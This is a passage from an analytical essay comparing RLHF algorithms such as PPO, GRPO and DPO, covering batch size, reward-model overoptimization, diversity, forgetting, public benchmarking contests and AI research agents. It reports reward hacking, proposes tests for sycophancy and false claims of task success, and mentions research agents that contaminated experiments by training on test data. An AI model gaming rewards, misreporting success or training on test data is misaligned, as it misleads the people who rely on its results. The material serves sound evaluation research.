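| Terminal tasks, 4B | 128 and 512 | Both tested versions of PPO ahead, by up to 5.9 points |
| Terminal tasks, 4B | 2,048 | PPO and GRPO within 0.6 points |

In the terminal tasks, an agent issues commands for up to 64 turns before it gets a reward. PPO kept its advantage up to larger batch sizes there than in mathematics, and the pattern was similar for simulated robots. On a pendulum task, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its value model at a batch size of 4 when episodes had 5 actions, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200. Longer episodes make GRPO's gradient noisier because each reward is credited to more actions.

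Comparing the methods by compute led to a similar conclusion. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512 and used about 91 GPU-hours, compared with 342 for GRPO. But at 2,048 answers per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

The overall pattern is better supported than any exact crossover point. Wei and colleagues used three seeds for mathematics but only one for terminal tasks, so the 5.9-point lead there doesn't account for variation between training runs. Choosing the best of three PPO versions also favors PPO slightly. GRPO was at a disadvantage with a batch of four, where it compared just two answers per prompt and had no learning signal when both were right or both were wrong. A tie in their tests means only that the difference was within two standard errors.

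### What carries over to PPO in RLHF

These experiments give little reason to think GRPO is inherently better than PPO. They also don't show that the original PPO recipe is close to optimal. The strongest PPO results come from pretrained or otherwise improved value models, and several useful improvements, such as CISPO's loss and better numerical precision, don't require a value model. A developer who trains on mathematics with about 1,000 answers per update can reasonably start with GRPO, but one who trains an agent on long, expensive tasks with small batches has good reason to test PPO.

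In ordinary chat training, short answers weaken the case for a value model. Wei and colleagues also gave their value models information that most RLHF value models can't have: the correct answer and a worked solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and desired final state in terminal tasks. No such information exists for a request for advice or a poem. Their estimates of when PPO wins may therefore be too favorable to PPO when applied to RLHF, even before considering errors in the reward model.

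The effect of batch size should still be worth testing with learned rewards, because graded scores don't remove the noise in sampled answers. A comparison of PPO and GRPO at a single batch size could favor either method, depending on the size. A better test would compare them at a small and a large batch size, with each method tuned separately at both. It would also include PPO at $\lambda=1$, to separate the benefit of a learned baseline from that of token-level credit.

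## Effects on reward hacking, diversity and forgetting

Two algorithms can reach the same reward but produce different models. One model might give every user the same phrasing, or lose skills that the other keeps. This could happen because one algorithm moved its policy further from the reference model, or because both moved equally far but changed different behaviors.

Comparing saved checkpoints at equal reward, and then at equal KL divergence from the reference model, can separate these causes. If algorithm A forgets more than B at equal reward but the same amount at equal KL, A's greater distance from the reference model explains the extra forgetting. If A still forgets more at equal KL, distance can't be the whole explanation.

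The matched-reward test matters more for choosing an algorithm, because earning the same reward with less damage is an advantage whatever the reason. The matched-KL test shows whether a stronger KL penalty or stopping training earlier would reduce the damage to the other algorithm's level, though either change would probably also lower the reward.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without a matching gain in the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far PPO and best-of-n sampling can raise a proxy reward before the true reward falls. A 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold model, stood in for the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million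 to 3 billion parameters.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold model's scores, measured as gains over that policy, followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the methods, and this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty's weight. Best-of-n peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and loses its whole gain at four times the KL at its peak. PPO peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak. The best-of-n formula came from data up to 1,000 samples per prompt, or 6 nats, and predicted results up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats.

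PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also far more before further optimization lowered it. But some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the proxy or gold score, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score then peaked higher. Most of the difference at equal KL therefore probably came from how much KL each method used to raise the proxy score, and a smaller part from how each exploited the proxy.

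Within PPO, runs with different KL penalties had the same gold score at the same KL, so the penalty worked like stopping early. It raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings, which were mostly PPO defaults.

For the gold score to fall as it did, the proxy must make worse errors on the unusual answers that optimization finds, or its errors must follow some other pattern. Random errors can't explain the fall, because if they were independent, normally distributed noise that varied as much as the true reward, each extra proxy point would still add half a gold point. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the fall, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

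Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While the KL budget is the limit, quadrupling it doubles the bound. Once data is the limit, ten times as many comparisons add little. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 11%.

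The bound covers every training algorithm because the policy may use the comparisons in any way. However, it assumes independent rewards, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset, whereas real reward models generalize to similar answers. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They optimized with best-of-n and with policy tilting, which reweights answers by their reward, so the shape still needs a test with PPO.

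Comparisons between online algorithms should also match the proxy score. Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO at the same training step, when DPPO's reward was much higher, so a matched-reward test would need an earlier DPPO checkpoint. If the two policies were equally good at equal reward, DPPO's only advantage would be faster training.

The same design works for specific faults such as sycophancy and deception. To study sycophancy, a team could train policies with PPO, RLOO and online DPO on one reward model, pick checkpoints with equal proxy scores, and count how often each policy abandons a correct answer when a user objects. To study deception, the team could give the policies tasks they can't complete and count how often each claims to have completed them.

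### Over-optimization in DPO

Offline DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its answers can also get worse with more training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ each. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

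For DPO, IPO and SLiC, win rates rose with KL and then fell. The runs with the loosest KL limits peaked after only a quarter of the data. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two methods. The 1-billion-parameter models began to over-optimize almost immediately. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the policy's implied preferences reliably showed which checkpoint was best. A length penalty changed the curves but didn't prevent the decline.

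Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as their formula, so the shape of the curve doesn't show that DPO and PPO fail for the same reason. Rafailov and colleagues did not train PPO, so their results also don't show which method reaches the higher peak. A direct test would train both methods on the same comparisons, each with several values of $\beta$, and have people compare their checkpoints at equal KL and also their best checkpoints.

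### When DPO makes preferred answers less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answer along with the rejected one, an effect known as likelihood displacement. Part of this is unavoidable. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble the reference model's own samples. For such samples,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

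which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two answers half the time each, and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time. The average log-ratio is then −0.51, even though the policy has only learned to favor one of them. The identity holds for PPO as well. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, win rates first improved as the preferred answers became less likely and got worse only later.

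The danger depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Suppose a model sometimes gives a short refusal to an unsafe request, sometimes gives a long one, and otherwise complies, and the short refusal is labeled as preferred to the long one in the training pair.

| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Short refusal (preferred) | 40% | 30% |
| Long refusal (rejected) | 40% | 5% |
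| Compliance | 20% | 65% |

These hypothetical changes lower the DPO loss because the short refusal, which was as likely as the long one, is now six times as likely. But the model now refuses 35% of the time instead of 80%. The two refusals share many words, so an update that makes one less likely can easily make the other less likely too.

Researchers could test whether DPO itself causes such a shift by comparing it with PPO or online DPO at equal KL on the unsafe prompts and counting refusals in fresh samples. Tracking only the probabilities of the two training answers would miss the rise in compliance.

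### Diversity

Concern about diversity predates the current reasoning models. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low output entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models and notes that their probabilities may become less well calibrated. These effects could come from the reward, how far training moved the model from its starting point, or the algorithm.

More recently, Ba and colleagues trained models with GRPO and with evolution strategies, using the same task and reward for both methods. The table gives average accuracy with one try, then the share of problems solved at least once in 32 tries. They trained the first three models on grade-school math and evaluated them on six varied tests. They trained and tested the last model on harder math.

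| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO was better with one try and evolution strategies with 32. For the largest model, evolution strategies slightly lowered accuracy on a single try.

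Ba and colleagues matched the methods by compute, and GRPO gained more accuracy. A rough calculation for Llama suggests that this larger gain doesn't fully explain GRPO's narrower coverage. If GRPO's coverage fell linearly as its accuracy rose, a GRPO checkpoint with 45.9% accuracy would solve about 77.6% of problems in 32 tries, whereas evolution strategies solved 80.4%. The real relationship may not be linear, but testing GRPO's intermediate checkpoints would settle the question.

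A model can solve more problems in 32 tries without having more varied solutions. A policy that writes only one correct solution, 20% of the time, succeeds within 32 tries 99.9% of the time. Fu and colleagues also point out that token entropy can be high because a model makes many different mistakes. For a stricter test, they took problems that both models being compared could solve, drew the same number of correct answers from each model, and counted the distinct strategies. On this test, VEPO, which rewards unusual correct answers, found more strategies than GRPO.

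Diversity should first be compared at equal reward, because producing a narrower range of answers itself increases KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives four answers equally often and two are correct. A policy that splits its answers equally between the two correct ones has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, while one that always gives the same correct answer has 1.39. Both have perfect accuracy. A comparison at equal KL would use an earlier checkpoint from the algorithm that produced the second policy. That checkpoint would be less accurate and probably more varied, so the comparison could miss the loss of diversity.

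### Why online training may forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model with different settings, then tested six kinds of prior ability, including coding and following instructions. GRPO models kept more prior ability than SFT models with the same score on the new task, although GRPO had no explicit KL penalty.

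Their explanation is that online training finds solutions close to the starting model. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Filtering out the wrong answers leaves A at 75% and B at 25%. This is the closest policy that is always right, at 0.92 nats from the starting model. Supervised training on demonstrations that all use B would give a policy 2.30 nats away. Staying close to the starting model is compatible with GRPO's loss of diversity, since a policy that always gave A would be only 1.20 nats away.

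Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation in a small image-classification experiment, where KL on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimize KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In their experiments with language models, KL accounted for 71% of the variation.

They also used the science task to separate the effect of fresh samples from that of penalizing wrong answers. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that learned only from correct answers changed the model less and caused less forgetting than SFT and SimPO, which both trained offline. Because SimPO penalizes wrong answers, the difference appears to come from fresh samples.

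The theory is less complete than the experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the policy gradient minimizes KL from the new policy to the old one, but the proof relies on assumptions that a neural network doesn't satisfy. KL in the opposite direction, from the old policy to the new one, predicted forgetting best, although both directions predicted it well in the small experiment.

Other theoretical accounts also depend on their assumptions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that, in a toy model, SFT can forget less than reinforcement learning when the starting policy has one cluster of behavior, but the order reverses when it has several. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), SFT on new data alone erases an old cluster and KL-regularized reinforcement learning keeps it, but only the reinforcement learning target includes the old behavior. *Learning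 Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) attributes forgetting to SFT also fitting the style of its demonstrations, which can disturb earlier predictions even when every label is correct.

### Challenges to RL's Razor

The main objection is that SFT may have forgotten more because of its training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) chose learning rates and batch sizes based on both performance on the new task and retention of prior abilities. On a tool-use task, one SFT run scored 1.0 points lower than another but kept 9.3 points more prior ability. In a separate test that trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions, a well-tuned SFT run matched GRPO's score with almost no forgetting.

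These results show that learning without forgetting doesn't require online training. They don't refute the KL explanation, because a lower learning rate may work by keeping the policy closer to its starting point. Joshi and colleagues mostly compared SFT with self-distillation, an online method in which a copy of the model that is given the demonstration guides the model's own attempts. On bar-exam questions, self-distillation still did better, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4 points of prior ability, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

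Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a more direct conflict with the KL explanation in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. Their reinforcement-learning model kept more prior ability than their SFT model, despite a larger KL divergence from the original. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the original model used for the task, compared with 52% for SFT. However, they trained only one 3-billion-parameter model, started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, and measured KL on the tests of prior ability. RL's Razor makes its prediction about KL on the new task, so their result isn't a clean counterexample.

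In robot control, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that avoiding forgetting required combining online reinforcement learning with a large pretrained model and LoRA. In language models, however, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found only a negligible loss of instruction following in several DeepSeek-R1-Distill models after reinforcement learning.

The distance a model's weights move during training is a poor substitute for KL in predicting forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found it much less predictive, and Joshi and colleagues couldn't use it to distinguish runs with forgetting from runs without it. In Ba and colleagues' experiments, evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet the models mostly kept their abilities on other tasks.

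If the KL explanation is right, PPO should cause about as much forgetting as GRPO or RLOO at the same KL on the new task. This is an extrapolation, because RL's Razor tested GRPO and a simple version of REINFORCE with rewards for correct answers. A direct test would train models on the same prompts with PPO, GRPO and SFT tuned for retention, then compare how well they keep prior abilities, first at equal task scores and then at equal KL.

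### Measurements to add to a comparison

Each method needs enough saved checkpoints to find close matches.

| Measurement | How to take it | What to match |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Have people or a gold model score checkpoints throughout training | Proxy score |
| Sycophancy and deception | Count right answers abandoned under pressure and false claims of success | Proxy score |
| Diversity | Count distinct strategies among equal numbers of correct answers | Accuracy, then KL |
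| Forgetting | Test untrained skills, especially code, math and instruction following, where Joshi and colleagues found most of the loss | New-task score, then KL |
| Shifts in refusals | Sample new answers to unsafe and harmless requests | KL on those requests |
| Distance moved | Estimate KL in both directions, on training prompts and on unrelated ones | Reward |

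## Getting companies to run and publish comparisons

A convincing test of PPO has to compare several well-tuned methods, using multiple random seeds and at least one large model. The companies that train frontier models have the compute to do this, and some of them have probably run such tests already. Their results may not settle the question for everyone else, because outsiders may never see them and each company tests algorithms on its own reward models and software.

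### Why results stay private

A company that finds a better algorithm can gain an advantage by keeping it from rivals. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training method from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. But researchers at Google and Meta published two of the largest comparisons, and DeepSeek, ByteDance and MiniMax published the algorithms behind their reasoning models. We can only infer their motives, but a successful new algorithm attracts far more users, citations and job applicants than a test in which nothing beat the existing method.

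METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, describes a related problem in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The official history lists only ideas that set a record, so nobody can see how many other ideas failed. RLHF papers may have the same gap. We would expect to see the recent wins for improved value models if the improvements were real, but also if researchers published mainly their successes.

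Production systems probably discourage tests too. A team that has used GRPO for two years has software, monitoring and experience that suit GRPO, so the result of its first PPO run would partly reflect how little work it had put into PPO. This is an inference, but there is good evidence that differences in engineering can distort a comparison. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found performance gaps as large as 60% between two software frameworks running the same training tasks, until they adopted newer features and better practices.

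The best-documented obstacle is the amount of compute that comparisons require. Meta's study with outside collaborators used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and Kasimbeg and colleagues cut the number of tuning trials in their contest from 20 to five, mainly to save compute. A company that runs a comparison also can't use those GPUs to train something else at the same time.

### AlgoPerf

Kasimbeg and colleagues were reporting on AlgoPerf, the closest precedent for a public contest between RLHF algorithms. AlgoPerf compares general methods for training neural networks, such as Adam. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced it, attributed stalled progress to the lack of a standard, convincing way to compare methods. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks, opened the contest in November 2023 with a deadline of March 2024. Ten teams submitted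 18 entries, of which MLCommons could score 15.

The contest had eight main tasks, called workloads, including translation, speech recognition and the reconstruction of medical scans. Each workload fixed the dataset, the model, the target score and the time limit, and every run used a machine with eight V100 GPUs. The translation model, for example, had about 13 hours to reach its target score, which measured overlap with human translations. An entry that missed the target counted as taking infinite time.

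Entrants could change only how the algorithm updated the weights, what it stored between updates, how it selected data and what batch size it used. They could choose a batch size for each workload but couldn't write any other workload-specific rules. They competed under one of two sets of tuning rules.

| | External tuning | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What the entrant supplies | A range of settings to search, or a list of five configurations | An algorithm with no settings left to choose |
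| Trials | Five, of which the fastest counts | One |
| Time spent on tuning | Free, within the five trials | Counts as training time |
| Time limit | Standard | Three times as long |
| Repeats | Five, with new seeds; the median counts | Five, with new seeds; the median counts |
| Winner | Distributed Shampoo (Meta) | Schedule Free AdamW (Meta and Samsung AI) |
| Average speed-up over the baseline | 28% | 8% |

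The final score depended on how close an entry came to the fastest time on each workload. If the fastest entry took 10 hours, one that took 14 counted as within a factor of 1.5 but not within a factor of 1.2. The organizers calculated the share of workloads on which each entry came within a given factor, then averaged that share over a range of factors. An entry that was fastest on every workload would score 1.

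The contest's scoring rewarded reliability. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two of the eight workloads, and no entry reached the target on all of them. Ranking by average speed-up would have put CASPR Adaptive third, even though it had a valid time on only four workloads and its contest score was below the baseline's. That average counts a failed run as if it had succeeded just after the time limit.

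Five entries beat the baseline under the external tuning rules, but only the winner did under the self-tuning rules. MLCommons had set aside $50,000 in prizes but paid only $25,000, to the Distributed Shampoo team. It didn't award the other prize because the rules required a second entry to beat the baseline, and that entry had to come from a team with no ties to the employers of the working group's chairs.

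Google supplied the computing power for scoring, about 49,000 hours on the eight-GPU machines, or 394,000 GPU-hours. Even at an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, scoring cost about eight times the whole prize pool. Teams from Google, Meta and Samsung were therefore probably attracted less by the prize money than by a free and credible test of their methods.

Two features of AlgoPerf would address weaknesses in the RLHF literature. First, the rules required MLCommons to release every entry, and its *Benchmark Suite Results* page also links to the training logs, so the methods that lost are public too. Second, each method came from people who wanted it to win, whereas in most RLHF papers the people who tune PPO hope to beat it. In a similar RLHF contest, PPO's supporters could enter their own version, with a pretrained value model and a sensible range for $\lambda$.

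### What an RLHF contest would have to change

Time to a target score works as a measure in AlgoPerf because a translation model that reaches the target has learned to translate better, at least on the validation data. A higher score from a reward model doesn't guarantee better answers. Suppose the target is a reward of 2. Method A reaches it in 10 hours by training the model to write long, confident answers, which people prefer to the reference model's answers in 52% of comparisons. Method B takes 15 hours, and people prefer its model's answers in 65% of comparisons. Method A would win the contest, although Method B produced the better model.

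Separate competitions for optimization and for quality would avoid this. In the optimization competition, the organizers would fix the reward model and $\beta$ and measure how long each method takes to reach a given value of $J$. Methods would be allowed to exploit the reward model's mistakes, because this competition would only test how well they maximize $J$.

In the quality competition, entrants would train on one reward model and hidden judges would score the results. Entrants would have to pick their final checkpoint without seeing those scores. If the clock stopped when a policy first reached the hidden target, an entrant could win with a policy that got worse soon afterward. The organizers could also disqualify policies that lost too much coding ability or started to abandon correct answers under pressure.

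Human judgment would be a new expense. Eighteen entries on three tasks, with five seeds each and 1,000 test prompts per model, would need 270,000 comparisons. That would fall to 36,000 if a strong reward model were used to pick four finalists and people judged three seeds of each. Training costs would be closer to AlgoPerf's. The earlier hypothetical budget for small models was 4,200 GPU-hours per method. At that rate, 18 entries on three tasks would take about 227,000 GPU-hours, or $680,000 at $3 per hour.

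Three tasks may be too few, though. The rankings changed substantially when Kasimbeg and colleagues rescored the contest on just three of its workloads, whereas removing one workload at a time from the full set changed the winners in only one case.

RLHF entrants would also need to control more than AlgoPerf allowed, including the number of answers per prompt, the value model and the age of the samples. The organizers should provide the software that generates answers, so that a faster sampler doesn't look like a better algorithm. In the optimization competition, they should also stop entrants from altering the reward, because a change such as a length penalty might improve the answers without being a better way to maximize the original objective.

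Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend dropping an AlgoPerf safeguard that tested entries on modified versions of the workloads, for example with a different activation function. The organizers ran these tests after entrants had submitted their code, and an entry that failed a modified version lost its score on the original. The tests took a lot of work, barely changed the ranking and may have been useful mainly as a deterrent. They would probably be worth keeping for RLHF, because an entrant could otherwise spend months finding settings that exploit one known reward model. Training each entry on a new reward model, chosen after the deadline, would make that much harder.

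### Other ways to get public evidence

Alternatives to a contest differ in who pays and how easily someone could bias the result. The table is an assessment of the incentives, not a record of misconduct.

| Approach | Who pays | What it would reveal | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | Sponsors pay for scoring, entrants for development | Which complete method works best under fixed rules | Exploit the reward model; overfit to known tasks |
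| Open laboratory | Donors, universities and cloud sponsors | Failed runs as well as successful ones | Try ideas privately and post only the promising ones |
| Shared training code | The maintainers and their employers | Differences that don't come from separate code bases | Choose defaults that suit one method |
| Compute grants | Governments, charities or cloud companies | Tests that academic groups couldn't otherwise afford | Report only the favorable runs |
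| Registered reports | The researchers or their funder | Null results | Run the experiment before registering it; choose a weak baseline |
| Rankings without recipes | The company that ran the tests | Which methods hold up in production | Publish only convenient rankings |

Open laboratories already do part of this work. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, releases data, code and training recipes with its models, including Tülu 3, and its researchers took part in Ivison and colleagues' comparison of PPO and DPO. Marin, which began at Stanford, publishes the plan and code for each experiment before running it and leaves the results up even if the idea fails. Neither can show what happens with a frontier company's reward models, but other researchers can inspect a failed run and work out whether the algorithm or its settings caused the failure.

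Public experiments can also influence what companies do. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The third record introduced an optimizer called Muon, which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used in far larger models. An RLHF speedrun would be cheap to start, but it would need a public log of failed attempts and a hidden judge, for the same reason a formal contest would need one.

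Shared code removes one source of unfairness, but a bug in it can affect every comparison that uses it, as happened with the seed bug in Li's framework. In the speedrun, compiled code silently ignored one setting for months before an AI system found the error. Running a few important comparisons in a second code base would help catch such bugs.

A compute grant could require recipients to publish every run, including tuning and failures, within a fixed time. Combining the grant with a registered report would also give researchers credit for null results, because the journal reviews the question and plan before the experiment and agrees to publish the result whatever it is. This suits a test of whether PPO and GRPO are equivalent within one point, since the researchers have to choose the margin in advance anyway. The drawback is that if the review takes six months, the chosen model and algorithms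 may be out of date before training starts.

The least demanding option for companies is limited disclosure, in which a developer publishes the order in which PPO, GRPO and online DPO finished but not the data or the exact settings. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a forum summary of Casper and colleagues' survey, argues for disclosure more broadly, partly because it would help researchers track progress on RLHF's problems. But a ranking alone would tell them little, because batch size, answer length and tuning can each reverse the order. A useful disclosure would include at least those three details, the type of reward, the model's approximate size, the number of seeds and an interval for each difference. An outside auditor could check the logs to confirm that the company hadn't left out comparisons with inconvenient results.

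### Whether research agents make the experiments cheap

AI agents can now train language models with little help, which could lower the cost of comparisons. PostTrainBench, a test of this ability, gives an agent ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve a small model. At $3 per GPU-hour, each attempt costs $30 in computing time, plus the cost of running the agent.

Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,338 of these attempts in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*. They describe the agents as reliable at carrying out a training plan, although by their count only 900 attempts launched any training. The agents rarely tried a different approach. Of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, only 74 differed in the type of algorithm, the source of data or the sequence of training stages. The first choice of training method depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually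 began with full supervised fine-tuning, and Codex CLI with methods that train only a small number of weights.

A follow-up experiment added a second agent to review the results and make suggestions, but this didn't solve the problem. The main agent adopted all 22 suggestions about details such as settings and output format, and none of the 21 about changing strategy. In one case it wrote a script for reinforcement learning and never ran it. When a person told the agent to switch strategies halfway through, it scored up to 17 points higher than when it continued on its own. Agents like these are therefore poor at deciding which algorithms to compare, but they may be quite good at carrying out a comparison someone else designed.

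*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a system that searches for improvements to GRPO. POISE proposes a change, writes the code, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and uses the results to choose the next change. It tested GRPO and 63 variants with the same learning rate and batch size. The best variant raised a weighted average of six benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5.

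Much of that gain could come from picking the highest scorer among 63 variants. POISE used the same weighted average to guide its search, and 3.3 of the 4.6 points come from solving five more of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 tries. If every variant were only as good as GRPO, and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented but plausible figure), the best would beat GRPO's true score by about 3.5 points on average. A rerun with new seeds and new problems would show how much of the gain is real.

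Other evidence from 2026 is also mixed. METR found that four of the 77 speedrun records credited an AI agent alongside a person, and rated none of the four ideas as deep. METR draws only weak conclusions from this, because recent human records were similar and nobody disclosed how many attempts or how much computing power the agents needed. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that even powerful agents struggle to manage training without specialized tools. In preliminary runs by Lim and colleagues, the newer models Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave highly variable results or contaminated the experiment, for example by training on the test data. An agent that runs a comparison must therefore have no access to the final test.

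Agents save far more staff time than GPU time. *Athanor* (2026), another system for automated training research, notes that testing a single hypothesis can take hours of failure-prone GPU work. If the earlier $140,000 comparison also needed $100,000 of staff time, and agents saved 80% of that, the total cost would fall by only a third. The effect is likely to be largest for small experiments, where staff time is most of the cost. If any university group can compare ten algorithms on a small model in a week, a company gains little by hiding its own small tests, though its large tests would still be expensive and worth hiding.

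Agents could also make null results easier to publish. *Athanor* saves every request, result and checkpoint, so there is a complete log even if nobody writes up the failures. But when experiments are easy to run, more of them get run and there are more false positives, so a log of thousands of variants is useful only if someone reruns the best ones.

### The objection that better RLHF speeds up AI

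Some people concerned about AI risk would rather these comparisons not be published. Better RLHF makes AI systems more useful and profitable, so it may bring dangerous systems closer without making them safer. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) answered this objection to his own RLHF work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

He argued that researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder alignment problems. Proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, also require learning from expensive human judgments, so experience with RLHF carries over to them. It's easier to study RLHF's failures in a working system than to predict them. He also thought commercial developers would have adopted RLHF anyway, and that holding it back would have hidden how capable models were and led to more sudden progress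 later.

The argument about basic solutions only weakly supports comparing algorithms today. RLHF has been standard for years, and replacing PPO with GRPO wouldn't make debate any more feasible. Christiano himself didn't think all RLHF research helps with alignment. He wrote that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

His main critic in the discussion that followed pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The critic saw RLHF as almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that the chat interface and easy access mattered more, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The critic doubted this, because RLHF gives developers finer control over what a model won't say.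 By the end, Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated ChatGPT's effect at eight to 16 weeks.

Those figures are for the release of a whole product. Choosing a better algorithm for RLHF should matter much less than having RLHF at all, although a method that greatly reduced the cost of training reasoning models could be an exception. The critic also worried that ChatGPT would draw more companies into the race. That concern applies directly to published comparisons, because the developers they help most are those who can't afford to run their own.

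Another commenter argued that if RLHF would have arrived anyway, Christiano's early work had no benefit either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has both good and bad effects, which people have to weigh against each other. For algorithm comparisons, the balance depends on what companies already know. If the leading developers already know privately whether PPO beats GRPO, publishing the answer would hardly speed them up, but it would still inform safety researchers outside those companies. If the developers don't know, publishing could help both groups.

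The strongest safety case for comparisons comes from a dispute about RLHF's side effects. Several critics thought RLHF was less safe than imitation because it changes a model's behavior in ways that are hard to predict. One of them cited the narrow range of answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had trained that model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated examples, without reinforcement learning. A controlled comparison of RLHF and supervised fine-tuning could have shown which one narrows a model's answers.

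A study that reports only how fast each algorithm learns mathematics does little for safety and may well speed up capabilities. A study that compares policies at equal reward, measuring sycophancy, false claims of success and reward hacking, is much easier to justify. A company worried about helping its rivals could publish those measurements immediately and withhold the training recipe for a year. Until then, outsiders would have to trust that the company had tuned each method fairly, or rely on an auditor who had seen the logs.
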